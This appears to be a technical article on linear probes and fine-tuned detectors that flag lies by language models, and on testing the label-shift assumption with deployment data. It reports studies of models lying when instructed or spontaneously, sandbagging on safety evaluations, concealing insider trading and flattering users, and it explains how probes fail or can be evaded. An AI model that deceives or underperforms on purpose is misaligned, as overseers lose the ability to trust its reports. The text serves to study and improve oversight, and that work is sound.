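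Suppose the activation contains a number d, which is on average 1 higher for lies, and a number u, which is on average 3 higher for text from another author. For the model's own honest answers both average 0, and both have normal noise with variance 1. With honest answers from the model and lies from someone else in equal numbers, the best probe has log-odds

d + 3u − 5

It gives authorship three times the weight of dishonesty. If it flags every answer with log-odds above 0, the results are as follows.

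| | Lies flagged | Honest answers flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: another author wrote the lies | 94% | 5.7% | 0.99 |
| Deployment: the model wrote the lies | 10% | 5.7% | 0.59 |

At a base rate of 1%, prior correction predicts that 14% of flags will be correct, but the true figure is 1.8%. A probe that used only d would have had an AUROC of 0.76 in deployment. The false-positive rate is unchanged because the honest answers always came from the model, so an operator who checks only honest traffic will find nothing wrong. A held-out test set built the same way would show an AUROC of 0.99.

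Authorship is a stratum, like topic, but in deployment the model writes every response. The developer can keep the probe from using authorship as a shortcut by having the outside author who wrote the dishonest answers write honest ones too. Both classes are then off-policy, and the remaining risk is that their scores are shifted from those of the model's own responses.

To get more positives, Tyagi and Heimersheim instead had a language model expand a small set of real ones. This helped about as much as doubling the number of real positives, but adding too many generated examples hurt performance. One possible reason is that the probe learns to recognise the generating model's text.

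### Probes trained on each kind of response

Few studies directly compare probes trained on on-policy and off-policy responses. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained linear probes to decide which of a model's answers an expensive reviewer should check for deception. Their off-policy answers came from people or frontier models. For the on-policy set, they prompted the monitored model to give a truthful and a deceptive answer to each question, and kept the pairs that a second model verified. They acknowledge that this set is not strictly on-policy because of the prompting and selection.

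When both the training and test answers were off-policy, the AUROC was above 0.98. When an off-policy probe was applied to the model's own answers, the AUROC was lower and false positives rose sharply. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a threshold that caught nearly all the lies also flagged more than half of the truthful answers. Both classes in the training set were off-policy. Shifting all the scores equally would have left the AUROC unchanged, so such a shift can't be the whole explanation.

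On the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on the model's own answers and tested on off-policy text produced almost as many false positives as probes trained on off-policy text and tested on the model's own answers. When the training and test sets were both on-policy, the false-positive rate for that model stayed low up to a true-positive rate of 90%. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that a detector for on-policy answers needs on-policy training data. But their off-policy answers were also shorter and terser, so the probes may have failed because of length or style.

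CH-Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison for hallucinations, which they define as claims that the supplied source doesn't support. Llama-2-13b summarised news, replied in conversations using a given fact, and described restaurants from a list of attributes. The off-policy training sets used human-written responses, half of which no longer matched the source because someone had altered either the response or the source. The table shows how well probes trained on each kind of data detected hallucinations in Llama's own responses, measured by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate.

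| Task | Trained on Llama's responses | Trained on altered human examples | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Conversation | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The off-policy probe was no better than guessing on restaurant descriptions, even though it scored 0.99 on altered human examples. In the other direction, probes trained on Llama's responses scored 0.94 on altered restaurant examples but 0.17 on altered news summaries. Half of those summaries contained hallucinations, so an F1 of 0.17 means that the probe caught fewer than one in five of the summaries with hallucinations.

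F1 depends on the threshold, so these figures don't show whether all the scores shifted or the probe ranked responses less accurately. A reaction to unfamiliar authorship probably doesn't explain them, because Llama-2-13b is a base model, and the base model that Asvin G. and Lindsey tested processed its own text much like anyone else's. CH-Wang and colleagues point instead to differences between artificial errors and those that models make. They also trained probes on two other Llama-2 models reading the 13-billion-parameter model's responses, and found no significant difference in detection when the training and test responses came from the same source.

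In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence in favour of off-policy data. They trained probes on five chat models to detect invented names, dates and citations. Training also fine-tuned each model slightly through small sets of added weights, which does not happen with an ordinary linear probe. A probe's AUROC usually differed by only 0.02 to 0.04 when it was applied to another model's answers instead of its own model's. For a probe on Mistral-Small-24B, training on Llama-3.1-8B's answers instead of Mistral's changed the AUROC by at most 0.02.

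Two other studies of hallucinations got better results with model-specific data. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024), classifiers trained on a generic dataset always did worse than those trained on data built around the model's own knowledge and errors. A footnote in *HACK* (2025) reports a similar result. But a generic dataset ignores what the model knows, so the two kinds of dataset differ in what the labels mean as well as in their text.

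This is too little evidence to say how much off-policy training usually reduces performance. It suggests that how a response came about may matter more than who wrote it. In Obeso and colleagues' experiment, all the models answered the same kinds of question and made their errors spontaneously, and the probes transferred well. Transfer was worse when someone had created the errors on purpose or when the responses differed in length and style. The three studies with detailed results measured AUROC, F1 or error rates, which don't show how far off the prior-corrected probabilities would be.

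### Training on a model's own lies

If off-policy text were the main problem, training on a model's own lies should solve it. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, using about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. They asked a model a question neutrally and recorded its answer as its belief, then asked again under pressure, for instance by telling the model to act as a company's spokesperson. If the answers conflicted, GPT-5 reviewed the case with access to the correct facts. This review changed about a quarter of the labels, so even on-policy lies are hard to label.

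The examples covered 12 settings, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion) and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly or denying an ability). Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma-3 models on half of the lie types, with about 5,000 examples for each split and equal numbers of lies and truths. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types used in training, but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the untrained model whether it had lied.

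Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned the model to answer "Did you lie?" with a single token, rather than training a probe on its activations. They leave open whether methods that read internal representations would generalise better. Their result shows that on-policy examples aren't enough for this kind of detector, but it doesn't measure how much worse off-policy examples would have been.

A response labelled as a lie may not be a deliberate lie, for three reasons. First, the model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In one setting, a star next to an option led the model to choose it, and the model then justified the choice without mentioning the star. If the process that writes the justification has no information about the star's influence, training cannot teach the model to report it. Second, some labelled lies may be reflexes, as when an unsure model changes its answer because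 of how the user phrased the question. Third, the context may change what the model believes, so that a model playing a spokesperson isn't contradicting its beliefs, and the detector learns to recognise the role.

In each case, a detector can do very well in training by learning to recognize a particular setting. The transfer results fit this account. Training on false claims of being unable to draw ASCII art helped to detect deliberate underperformance at chess, since both involve a claimed inability, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

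For prior correction, the type of lie is then another stratum whose mix in deployment is unknown. Suppose a detector flags 80% of lies of the types it was trained on, 30% of other lies and 5% of honest answers. A lie is 16 times as likely as an honest answer to be flagged if all the lies are of familiar types, but only 6 times as likely if none are. Prior correction uses the factor of 16 in both cases, even if the model wrote every training example.

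## Behaviour produced on instruction

Developers who want examples of a model's own lies usually have to prompt for them, because chat models seldom lie otherwise. The prompt might tell the model to answer falsely or to play a character with something to hide. If the model writes these lies itself, the probe can't succeed just by detecting that someone else wrote the text. But operators worry about lies that nobody asked for, and a probe trained on requested lies may learn to detect the request instead of the lie.

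### A shifted class or a changed label

Instructed training data can break the label-shift assumption in two ways. First, the positive examples may differ between training and deployment even though the label means the same thing. For example, "positive" may mean a statement the model knows to be false in both settings, but the training lies are blunt and the deployment lies are subtle. Second, the label's meaning may change. If a developer marks every response to a "please lie" prompt as positive, the training label records what the prompt asked for, while the deployment label is meant to record what the model did.

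Write t = 1 if the prompt asked for a lie and y = 1 if the response is one. The scores of the training positives are then a mixture:

p(s | t = 1) = p(y = 1 | t = 1) · p(s | t = 1, y = 1) + p(y = 0 | t = 1) · p(s | t = 1, y = 0)

The second term covers responses in which the model was honest despite the instruction, and it can be large. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, asked Gemma 3 models 1,000 factual questions, once with a prompt to answer honestly and once with a prompt to give deliberately false answers. Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" responses were correct answers. The probe flagged these almost as well as real lies. On the 27-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was 0.998 on the test examples with correct answers and 1.000 on those with successful lies. Kumar notes that the probe could be detecting an intention to deceive or just the prompt.

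Suppose 35% of the training positives are correct answers to prompts that asked for a lie, and a calibrated probe can't distinguish them from lies. If the probe gives a response 99%, that is the probability that the prompt asked for a lie, while the probability that the response is a lie is only about 64%. Prior correction makes the confusion worse because the two labels have different base rates in deployment. Perhaps 1% of responses are lies, but almost no prompts ask for one. An operator who enters 1% as the prior combines the likelihood ratio for being asked to lie with the base rate of lying, so the result is not the probability of either.

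A developer can fix a changed label by checking the answers and relabelling the same responses. The correct answers in Kumar's data would then become negatives, which would be useful because they follow the same instruction as the lies. Relabelling does not fix a shifted class, which requires different examples.

### What counts as a lie

Relabelling also requires a definition of deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, want detectors for strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. They contrast it with conditioned behaviour, such as a dog whining at the door after learning to do so because it gets let into the garden. The owner wrongly concludes the dog needs the toilet, but the dog may have no idea what the owner thinks. One test is whether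 the dog tries something else once the owner becomes sceptical. The equivalent test for a language model is to change the prompt in ways that should matter to a strategic liar and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Role-play is harder to classify. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise say. In the prompt, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the President whether a facility is secure. Gemini's answer was false, but it also described the agent snapping to attention and holding the President's gaze, as a novelist would. MASK would label this answer dishonest, though the model may not have been trying to fool anyone.

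A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true. Hopkins and colleagues ran into this, among other problems, with their fine-tuned lie detectors. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. A dataset that labels "I am Qwen" as a lie may therefore be labelling sincere statements as lies.

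*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito et al., 2025) avoids the question of intent by defining a lie as a statement the model believes to be false. Smith and colleagues think this makes examples much easier to produce, but it still requires knowing what the model believes in each context. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) instead keeps the belief the same across contexts, counting a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, whatever character the model is playing.

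These definitions disagree about simple cases:

| Response | Did the prompt ask for deception? | Does it contradict the ordinary assistant? | Does it aim to create a false belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to lie, the model answers correctly | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Told to be a flat-earther, the model says the Earth is flat | No | Yes | Unclear |
| With no instruction, the model leaves a security breach out of a report | No | Not necessarily | Yes, if the omission is strategic |

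A probe can't be calibrated for all three labels at once. An operator has to choose the one that matters in deployment before asking whether the class-conditional distributions are stable.

### Probes trained on contrasting instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) obtained some of the most encouraging results for instructed data in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. Their best-known training set puts the same factual statement after two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive one. They supply the statement as the model's answer and discard its last five tokens (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*). The probe is therefore trained on activations from "The blue whale is the", which stops before "largest" or "smallest".

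The words are identical in the two classes, so the instruction alone determines the label. Von Klinski and colleagues say the statements are true scientific facts, in which case none of the positive training examples is a lie.

The probe nevertheless worked on Llama-3.3-70B in more elaborate scenarios. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip, and if it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information. Nobody tells it to lie. In another, the prompt tells the model to deliberately give wrong answers on safety evaluations, so the deception is still instructed. The AUROCs were above 0.96. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The trading result is good evidence that an instruction to deceive and an uninstructed lie can affect the activations in similar ways, although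 Smith and colleagues doubt whether a model playing a trading bot is really deceiving anyone.

Setting the threshold on ordinary chat leaves an important class of negatives untested, which is honest answers in situations that invite lying, such as a trading bot admitting to the tip. A probe that detected only secrets and pressure would rarely flag ordinary chat, such as a recipe, so it could pass the chat test while flagging honest and dishonest traders alike. The AUROCs offer some protection because they compare honest and deceptive responses to the scenarios, but they don't give the false-positive rate on honest traders at the chat threshold.

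Natarajan and colleagues found this kind of error when they trained a probe on the same pair of instructions in Gemma-2-9B. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and a customer asks whether the company knew about software problems before two crashes. The probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. It also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

Suppose a probe catches 97% of lies and flags 1% of ordinary chat. If 1% of responses are lies and all the honest responses are ordinary chat, about half of the probe's flags are correct. If 5% of the honest responses instead come from fiction or a pressured role, and the probe flags 30% of those, that share falls to 29%.

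### The instruction matters more than the topic

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the pair of instructions, the facts that follow them, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

They conclude that these probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of the statement. But one would also expect this result if every pair of instructions defined a slightly different label, since the classes differ only in the instruction. On one part of MASK, the default pair from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.37, and a pair about lying under pressure reached 0.70.

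Developers still have to work out which wording to use. Across ten test sets, the default pair averaged 0.69, and the single pair that did best on separate validation data averaged 0.72. Choosing the best pair for each test set with hindsight would have given 0.80. Natarajan and colleagues also picked the best pair on half of a test set and checked it on the other half, where it came first 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. This stability is useful, but choosing a pair this way requires labelled lies from the target setting, which someone training on instructed lies usually lacks.

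Because the facts matter so little, success on new topics is weak evidence that a probe will work on new kinds of lie. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. Probes trained on one topic had an AUROC of 1.0 on each of the other two. However, every lie came from the same template, which invited the model to play a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short direct question. A probe that detected only the game would also get 1.0 on every topic.

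Nyoma acknowledges this and suggests training on one way of eliciting lies and testing on another. In a separate experiment, probes transferred between model families with a mean AUROC of 0.93, which fell to 0.82 when the way of eliciting the lie also changed. Another test would keep the template and change the behaviour, for instance with a fiction game in which the character tells the truth. A probe that detects the template would give those honest answers high scores.

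### From requested lies to spontaneous ones

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared spontaneous and instructed lies in Llama-3.1-70B. Every prompt contained a scenario and a fact, and a user then asked about the fact. In the instructed set, the prompt told the model to be honest, to fabricate or to omit something. In the spontaneous set, the scenario only gave the model a reason to deceive. The labels came from the instruction in the first set and from a judge model, GPT-4.1 Mini, in the second, so the sets differed in what the label meant as well as in the kind of lie.

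For each set, Luikham calculated the direction from the average honest activation to the average deceptive one. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Between the two sets' directions, the cosine was 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. The lies in the two sets clearly have something in common, but their directions are still about 60 degrees apart.

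Probes trained on one kind of lie worked on the other, but not equally well.

| Training set | Test set | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The bottom row makes instructed training look better than it would be in practice, because it gives the best result from several combinations of token positions. In that combination, the probe was trained on the last token of the prompt and then applied to the response. A developer with no spontaneous lies to test on could not know that this combination was the best.

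The probe trained on instructed lies did much worse when it also had to name the kind of deception. In the spontaneous set, it correctly identified 99.5% of honest responses, but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. The probe trained on spontaneous lies identified 93% of fabrications and 77% of omissions.

A variant of the authorship example shows how this asymmetry can arise. Suppose two numbers in the activation, d and r, both average 0 for honest answers, with normal noise of variance 1. On average, d is 2 higher for every lie, and r is 4 higher when the prompt asks for a lie. The direction from honest answers to lies is then (2, 4) for instructed lies and (2, 0) for spontaneous ones, and the cosine between these directions is 0.45.

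The best probe for spontaneous lies uses only d, so it works equally well on both kinds, with an AUROC of 0.92. The best probe for instructed lies, trained on a balanced set, has log-odds

2d + 4r − 10

The probe's AUROC is above 0.999 on instructed lies but only 0.74 on spontaneous lies, of which it flags just 9%. For spontaneous lies, the true log likelihood ratio at score s is 0.2s + 1.6. This slope is a fifth of the one the probe uses, so adding a constant to the log odds can't correct the probabilities.

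Luikham offers two other explanations. Spontaneous lies may leave subtler traces, so a probe that can detect those lies also detects more obvious ones. Or the judge's less reliable labels may have stopped the probe from relying on features peculiar to one setting. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also covers only one model, and nobody has confirmed that the scenarios, which GPT-5 mini wrote, are realistic.

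Even so, the asymmetry is a reason to include whatever spontaneous lies are available in the training set, rather than assume that a larger number of instructed ones will work as well. It also means that a probe's high score on instructed lies is poor evidence of how it will do on spontaneous ones, even when a probe trained on spontaneous lies transfers almost perfectly to instructed ones. Spontaneous lies are hard to collect in sufficient numbers. Luikham's scenarios gave the model incentives to fabricate, but it rarely did.

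Choosing a direction by how well it controls the model would also be a mistake. Luikham added each direction to the activations while the model answered the spontaneous prompts. The instructed direction raised the judge's fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, while the spontaneous direction raised it only to 46. The instructed direction therefore caused more lying, even though its training set was worse for detecting lies.

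Hollinsworth and colleagues found a much larger gap in their lie detectors. When the model was instructed to deceive, the probe ranked the lie above a truthful answer to the same question in 90% to 100% of cases. Without that instruction, it did so in 53% to 72% of cases. At the threshold they used, the probe flagged 9% of spontaneous lies by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 2% by a 70-billion-parameter one.

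An overall detection rate would hide this, because only 122 of the 2,928 test lies from the larger model were spontaneous. A probe that caught 99% of the instructed lies and 2% of the spontaneous ones would catch 95% of all the lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the missed lies relied on omission and euphemism, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. Part of the gap may come from what the judge counted as a lie.

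### Scores that point the wrong way

Probes can fail to transfer even between two kinds of instructed lie. Kumar trained probes on factual questions, role-play and MASK, and tested each probe on all three. The table gives the AUROCs for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

| Trained on | Tested on factual questions | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
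| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Across four model sizes, the 24 transfers between datasets average 0.52, and 11 of them are below 0.5. Reading the activations at the layer that worked best for the new dataset didn't help. Results were similar on five other open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Probes trained on one of the role-play, insider-trading and underperformance datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had a mean AUROC of 0.47 on the other two. Those small models processed responses written by the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which may have contributed to the failure.

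An AUROC of 0.15 means that a random honest response scores higher than a random deceptive one 85% of the time, so the score misleads an operator who trusts it. If the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, honest responses score about 1.5 standard deviations higher than lies on average. A threshold that flags 5% of honest responses then catches about 0.1% of lies. If 1% of responses are lies, a flag lowers the probability that a response is a lie to about 0.02%.

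Changing the base rate can't fix this, because prior correction keeps the ranking, and the responses least likely to be lies still get the highest probabilities. Reversing the sign of the score would help, but the operator needs labelled examples from deployment to know that this is necessary. Results from a similar model aren't a reliable guide, since the role-play probe's AUROC on MASK was 0.85 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and 0.22 for the largest one.

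A probe's score can reverse if the probe relies on something that accompanies honesty in training but lying elsewhere. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this with 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Three models answered questions both in character and as an ordinary assistant. A probe could identify the false answers in that set from the system prompt alone, so the researchers also placed both answers after the same persona prompt.

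A further test separated whether an answer was true from whether it followed the instruction. For example, when the instruction is to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, the probe has to compare "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table shows AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B for some of the earlier probes and a new one by von Klinski and colleagues.

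| Training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
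| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Most of the earlier probes performed well until both answers came after the same prompt. This second test is somewhat artificial, because the model is unlikely to give the truthful answer while in character, and a probe may react to text the model wouldn't have written. But the obedience test points to a more general problem, because nearly all the earlier probes tended to rank the obedient wrong answer as more truthful than the disobedient correct one. If a probe scores disobedience as lying, its score can reverse when the model lies because its prompt calls for it.

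The new probe's training set includes questions that come with an instruction to give the wrong answer. The researchers supply both the right and the wrong answer and label each one by whether it is true. The obedient answer in these examples is the false one, so the probe can't treat obedience as a sign of truth. The perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, since the training data targeted that problem, but the persona questions are a more independent check.

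A probe that passes such tests may still rely on other shortcuts. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the obedience test and on two similar tests, one for how probable the answer was and one for whether it matched the persona's beliefs. But its AUROC was 0.17 when both answers followed the same persona prompt.

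## Testing the assumption with deployment data

Laboratory tests can't show how a probe will score a particular product's traffic. The easiest way to test the label-shift assumption on that traffic is to use the probe's unlabelled scores, because a running probe produces one for every request. These scores can sometimes show that the assumption is false, but they can't confirm that it holds.

If each class's scores have the same distribution as in training, the deployment scores must be a mixture of the two training distributions:

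q(s) = π · p(s | y = 1) + (1 − π) · p(s | y = 0)

The only unknown is π, the deployment base rate. If no value of π between 0 and 1 reproduces the observed scores, the scores of at least one class must have changed.

### Black-box shift estimation

The simplest use of this equation takes label shift for granted and solves for π. Lipton and colleagues call their version black-box shift estimation, because it needs only a classifier's outputs. With two classes, it works like this:

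1. Train the probe on half of the labelled data.
2. Choose a threshold and measure the true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) on the other half.
3. Run the probe on unlabelled deployment traffic and record the share it flags.
4. Solve for the base rate.

The flags come from both classes, so

share flagged = TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π)

π = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the rates are 80% and 5% and the probe flags 5.75% of traffic, the estimated base rate is 0.75/75, or 1%.

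Besides label shift, the method assumes that every class in deployment also occurs in the training data, and that the two rates differ. The probe can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as its error rates stay the same.

Now suppose the false-positive rate has changed to 19.8%, the figure for one linear probe on real users' prompts, while the true base rate is still 1%. The probe flags 0.8 × 1% + 0.198 × 99% = 20.4% of traffic. An operator who still assumes a 5% false-positive rate estimates the base rate as (20.4% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 20.5%. Out of 10,000 requests, the operator would expect about 1,640 of the 2,040 flags to be correct, but only 80 are.

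Any flagged share between 5% and 80% corresponds to some base rate, so the calculation reveals a problem only when the share falls outside that range. If the false-positive rate had instead fallen to 1%, the probe would flag 1.8% of traffic and the estimated base rate would be −4.3%. Lipton and colleagues replace negative class weights with zero before retraining a classifier. That is reasonable if the negative value arose by chance, but here it would hide evidence against the assumption.

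The estimate can also be poor when label shift holds. Suppose the true base rate is about 1%, and the probe's true-positive and false-positive rates are 80% and 5%. If the operator estimates the false-positive rate as 6% from held-out data, the estimated base rate is −0.3%. If the operator estimates it as 4%, the estimated base rate is 2.3%. One-point errors in the false-positive rate are common with 400 held-out negatives. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, prove that more unlabelled traffic can't remove this kind of error when labelled examples are scarce. When positives are rare, a stricter threshold with a much lower false-positive rate can help.

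Newer methods use the unlabelled data more efficiently but keep the same assumption. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) starts from the classifier's most confident predictions and updates the estimated class shares one example at a time. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) combines a few labels with many unlabelled examples to test whether the base rate has changed. The test controls false alarms even if the predictions are inaccurate. But Tenzer and colleagues explain that a change in the inputs implies a change in the base rate only if the inputs within each class have stayed the same. Lipton and colleagues' test for shift has the same limitation, so a significant result from either test is not evidence for label shift.

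### Testing the fit of the mixture

Repeating the calculation at several thresholds tests the assumption, because label shift implies the same base rate at all of them. In the earlier example, negatives score 0 on average and positives score 2, and both means rise by 0.5 in deployment. The true base rate is 1%.

| Threshold | Share of deployment traffic flagged | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|
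| 0 | 69% | 41% |
| 1 | 31% | 23% |
| 2 | 7.3% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 5% |

The four estimates disagree, so with enough data an operator could reject label shift without a single deployment label.

Vaz and colleagues turn this idea into a formal test that uses the whole distribution of scores, from labelled training data and unlabelled deployment data. For each possible base rate, the test mixes the two classes' training score distributions in that proportion. It then finds the largest gap, across all thresholds, between the predicted and observed shares of scores below the threshold. The test statistic is the smallest of these gaps over all base rates. In the example, a base rate of about 26% fits best but still leaves a gap of about 7.5 percentage points.

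Some gap is inevitable in finite samples. Vaz and colleagues estimate how large a gap to expect by drawing artificial samples, of the same sizes as the real ones, from smoothed versions of the training distributions, using the estimated base rate. The p-value is the share of these samples that fit at least as badly as the real data. A low p-value is evidence against fixed scores, the third of the four forms of label shift.

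The simulations used four families of scores, with a base rate of 20% in training and 60% in deployment. When label shift held, the test rejected it about 5% of the time, as intended. When only the negatives changed, the test usually detected the change, but it missed one case. In that simulation, the average score in training was 0 for negatives and 2 for positives, but in deployment it was 2 for both. All the deployment scores therefore looked like training positives, and the mixture fitted perfectly with a base rate of 100%, although the true rate was 60%.

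A less extreme version of this could easily happen to a probe. Suppose 19.7% of a product's harmless requests come from security professionals and score exactly like the training attacks, while all its other requests score as in training. The false-positive rate then rises from 5% to 19.8%, as in the example of black-box shift estimation. The deployment scores are an exact mixture of the training scores for attacks and for harmless requests, with a base rate of 20.5%, so the test passes no matter how much traffic the operator collects.

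The test can also barely detect changes among rare positives. At a base rate of 1%, positives can change the share of traffic above a threshold by at most one percentage point. If attackers disguised every attack so that it scored like a harmless request, the deployment scores would match those of the training negatives perfectly. The best-fitting base rate would then be 0%, and an operator might wrongly conclude that there were no attacks.

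Comparing activations as well as scores can expose some of these failures. Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the training examples by the estimated change in each class's share, then comparing their features with those of deployment examples. If label shift is a good approximation, the remaining difference should be about the size of the sampling error. The security professionals' requests may have different activations from attacks, even though the probe gives both the same scores. But a difference in activations alone doesn't mean that prior correction will fail.

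### A direct test with labels

A few labels can show that an estimated base rate is badly wrong. In the example with an estimate of 20.5%, an operator who labelled 20 randomly chosen flags would expect 16 to be attacks, but would typically find one or none.

*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2022) presents DetectShift, a framework with five formal tests for changes in the inputs, the labels, the two jointly, the inputs within each class, and the labels given the inputs. The test for changes in the inputs within each class tests the label-shift assumption directly, but it needs deployment labels. Only the test for changes in the inputs works without them, and it can't test the assumption by itself because a new base rate also changes the mix of inputs.

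The test for changes within each class is a direct test of label shift. It requires labelled examples from both training and deployment, and has four steps:

1. Pool the examples and mark each one as coming from training or deployment.
2. Train a classifier on part of the pool to predict the source of an example from its input and label.
3. On the remaining examples, use the classifier to estimate how much the two sources differ, and subtract the part that comes from the base rate.
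4. Shuffle the source marks among the positives and, separately, among the negatives. Recalculate the difference and repeat, for instance 100 times.

Shuffling the source labels within each class keeps the number of positives and negatives from each source the same, but removes any other difference between the sources. If the original difference is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, the inputs within at least one class have changed. The test controls the false alarm rate even if the source classifier is bad, but a bad classifier makes real changes harder to detect.

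Maia Polo and colleagues checked the test on two sets of Amazon reviews that differed only in their mix of star ratings. It correctly found no change among reviews with the same rating, while the other tests detected the different mix and its effects. In another experiment, they gradually replaced digit images from one collection with images from another. The share of each digit stayed about the same, and the test soon detected that the images of each digit had changed.

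The test is less sensitive to shifts in rare positives because it averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence over the classes in proportion to their share of the deployment data. At a base rate of 1%, positives get 1% of the weight. If scores are normal with variance 1, moving the positives by two standard deviations then has about the same effect on the statistic as moving the negatives by 0.2 standard deviations. An operator should therefore test each class separately.

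A few hundred labels may be too few to train a source classifier on activations, so running the test on the probe's score is more practical.

### How many labels are enough

Label shift leaves the true- and false-positive rates unchanged, so a simpler test is to compare the rates in deployment with those in training. This also gives the size and direction of any change. The operator should choose a few thresholds before looking at the deployment labels, and measure the training rates on held-out examples from the training distribution.

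A rate r measured on n independent examples has a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/n). With 400 deployment negatives, a false-positive rate of 5% produces about 20 flags and a rate of 10% about 40. An alarm set to go off at 28 or more flags will do so about 5% of the time when the rate is 5%, and about 98% of the time when it is 10%. Labeling a random sample of traffic will supply these negatives, with few labels wasted on positives.

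Positives are far harder to collect. The table shows how many positives a random sample contains at a base rate of 1%, and how precisely a true-positive rate of 80% can be estimated from them.

| Requests labelled | Expected positives | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4 points |
| 40,000 | 400 | 2 points |

Even after labelling 10,000 requests, the operator has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way.

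Labelling every flagged request and only a sample of the rest saves effort, but it leaves the true-positive rate uncertain. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are positive, and the probe catches 80% of positives and flags 5% of negatives. It then flags 575 requests, 80 of them positive, and misses 20 positives among the other 9,425. If the operator labels all the flagged requests and a random 1,000 of the rest, the labels give the exact precision for that traffic, but the random sample will contain only about two positives. The total number missed could then plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 68, which puts the true-positive rate between 54% and 97%.

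If an overall rate has changed, comparing rates within strata can show why. In the earlier example with two topics, the false-positive rate was 5.5% on the balanced set and 1.9% in deployment, but in both cases it was 10% on topic A and 1% on the other topic. This pattern is evidence that only the mix of topics has changed among the negatives. If the true-positive rates within each topic are also the same, a separate base rate for each topic may be enough, but it won't be if the rates within a topic have changed.

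However, each stratum needs its own sample. Of 400 random negatives in that example, only 40 are on topic A, so the standard error of the 10% rate is 4.7 points. Of 100 positives, only 20 are on other topics, where the true-positive rate of 60% has a standard error of 11 points. Testing many strata also produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if nothing has changed.

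### Certified thresholds on new data

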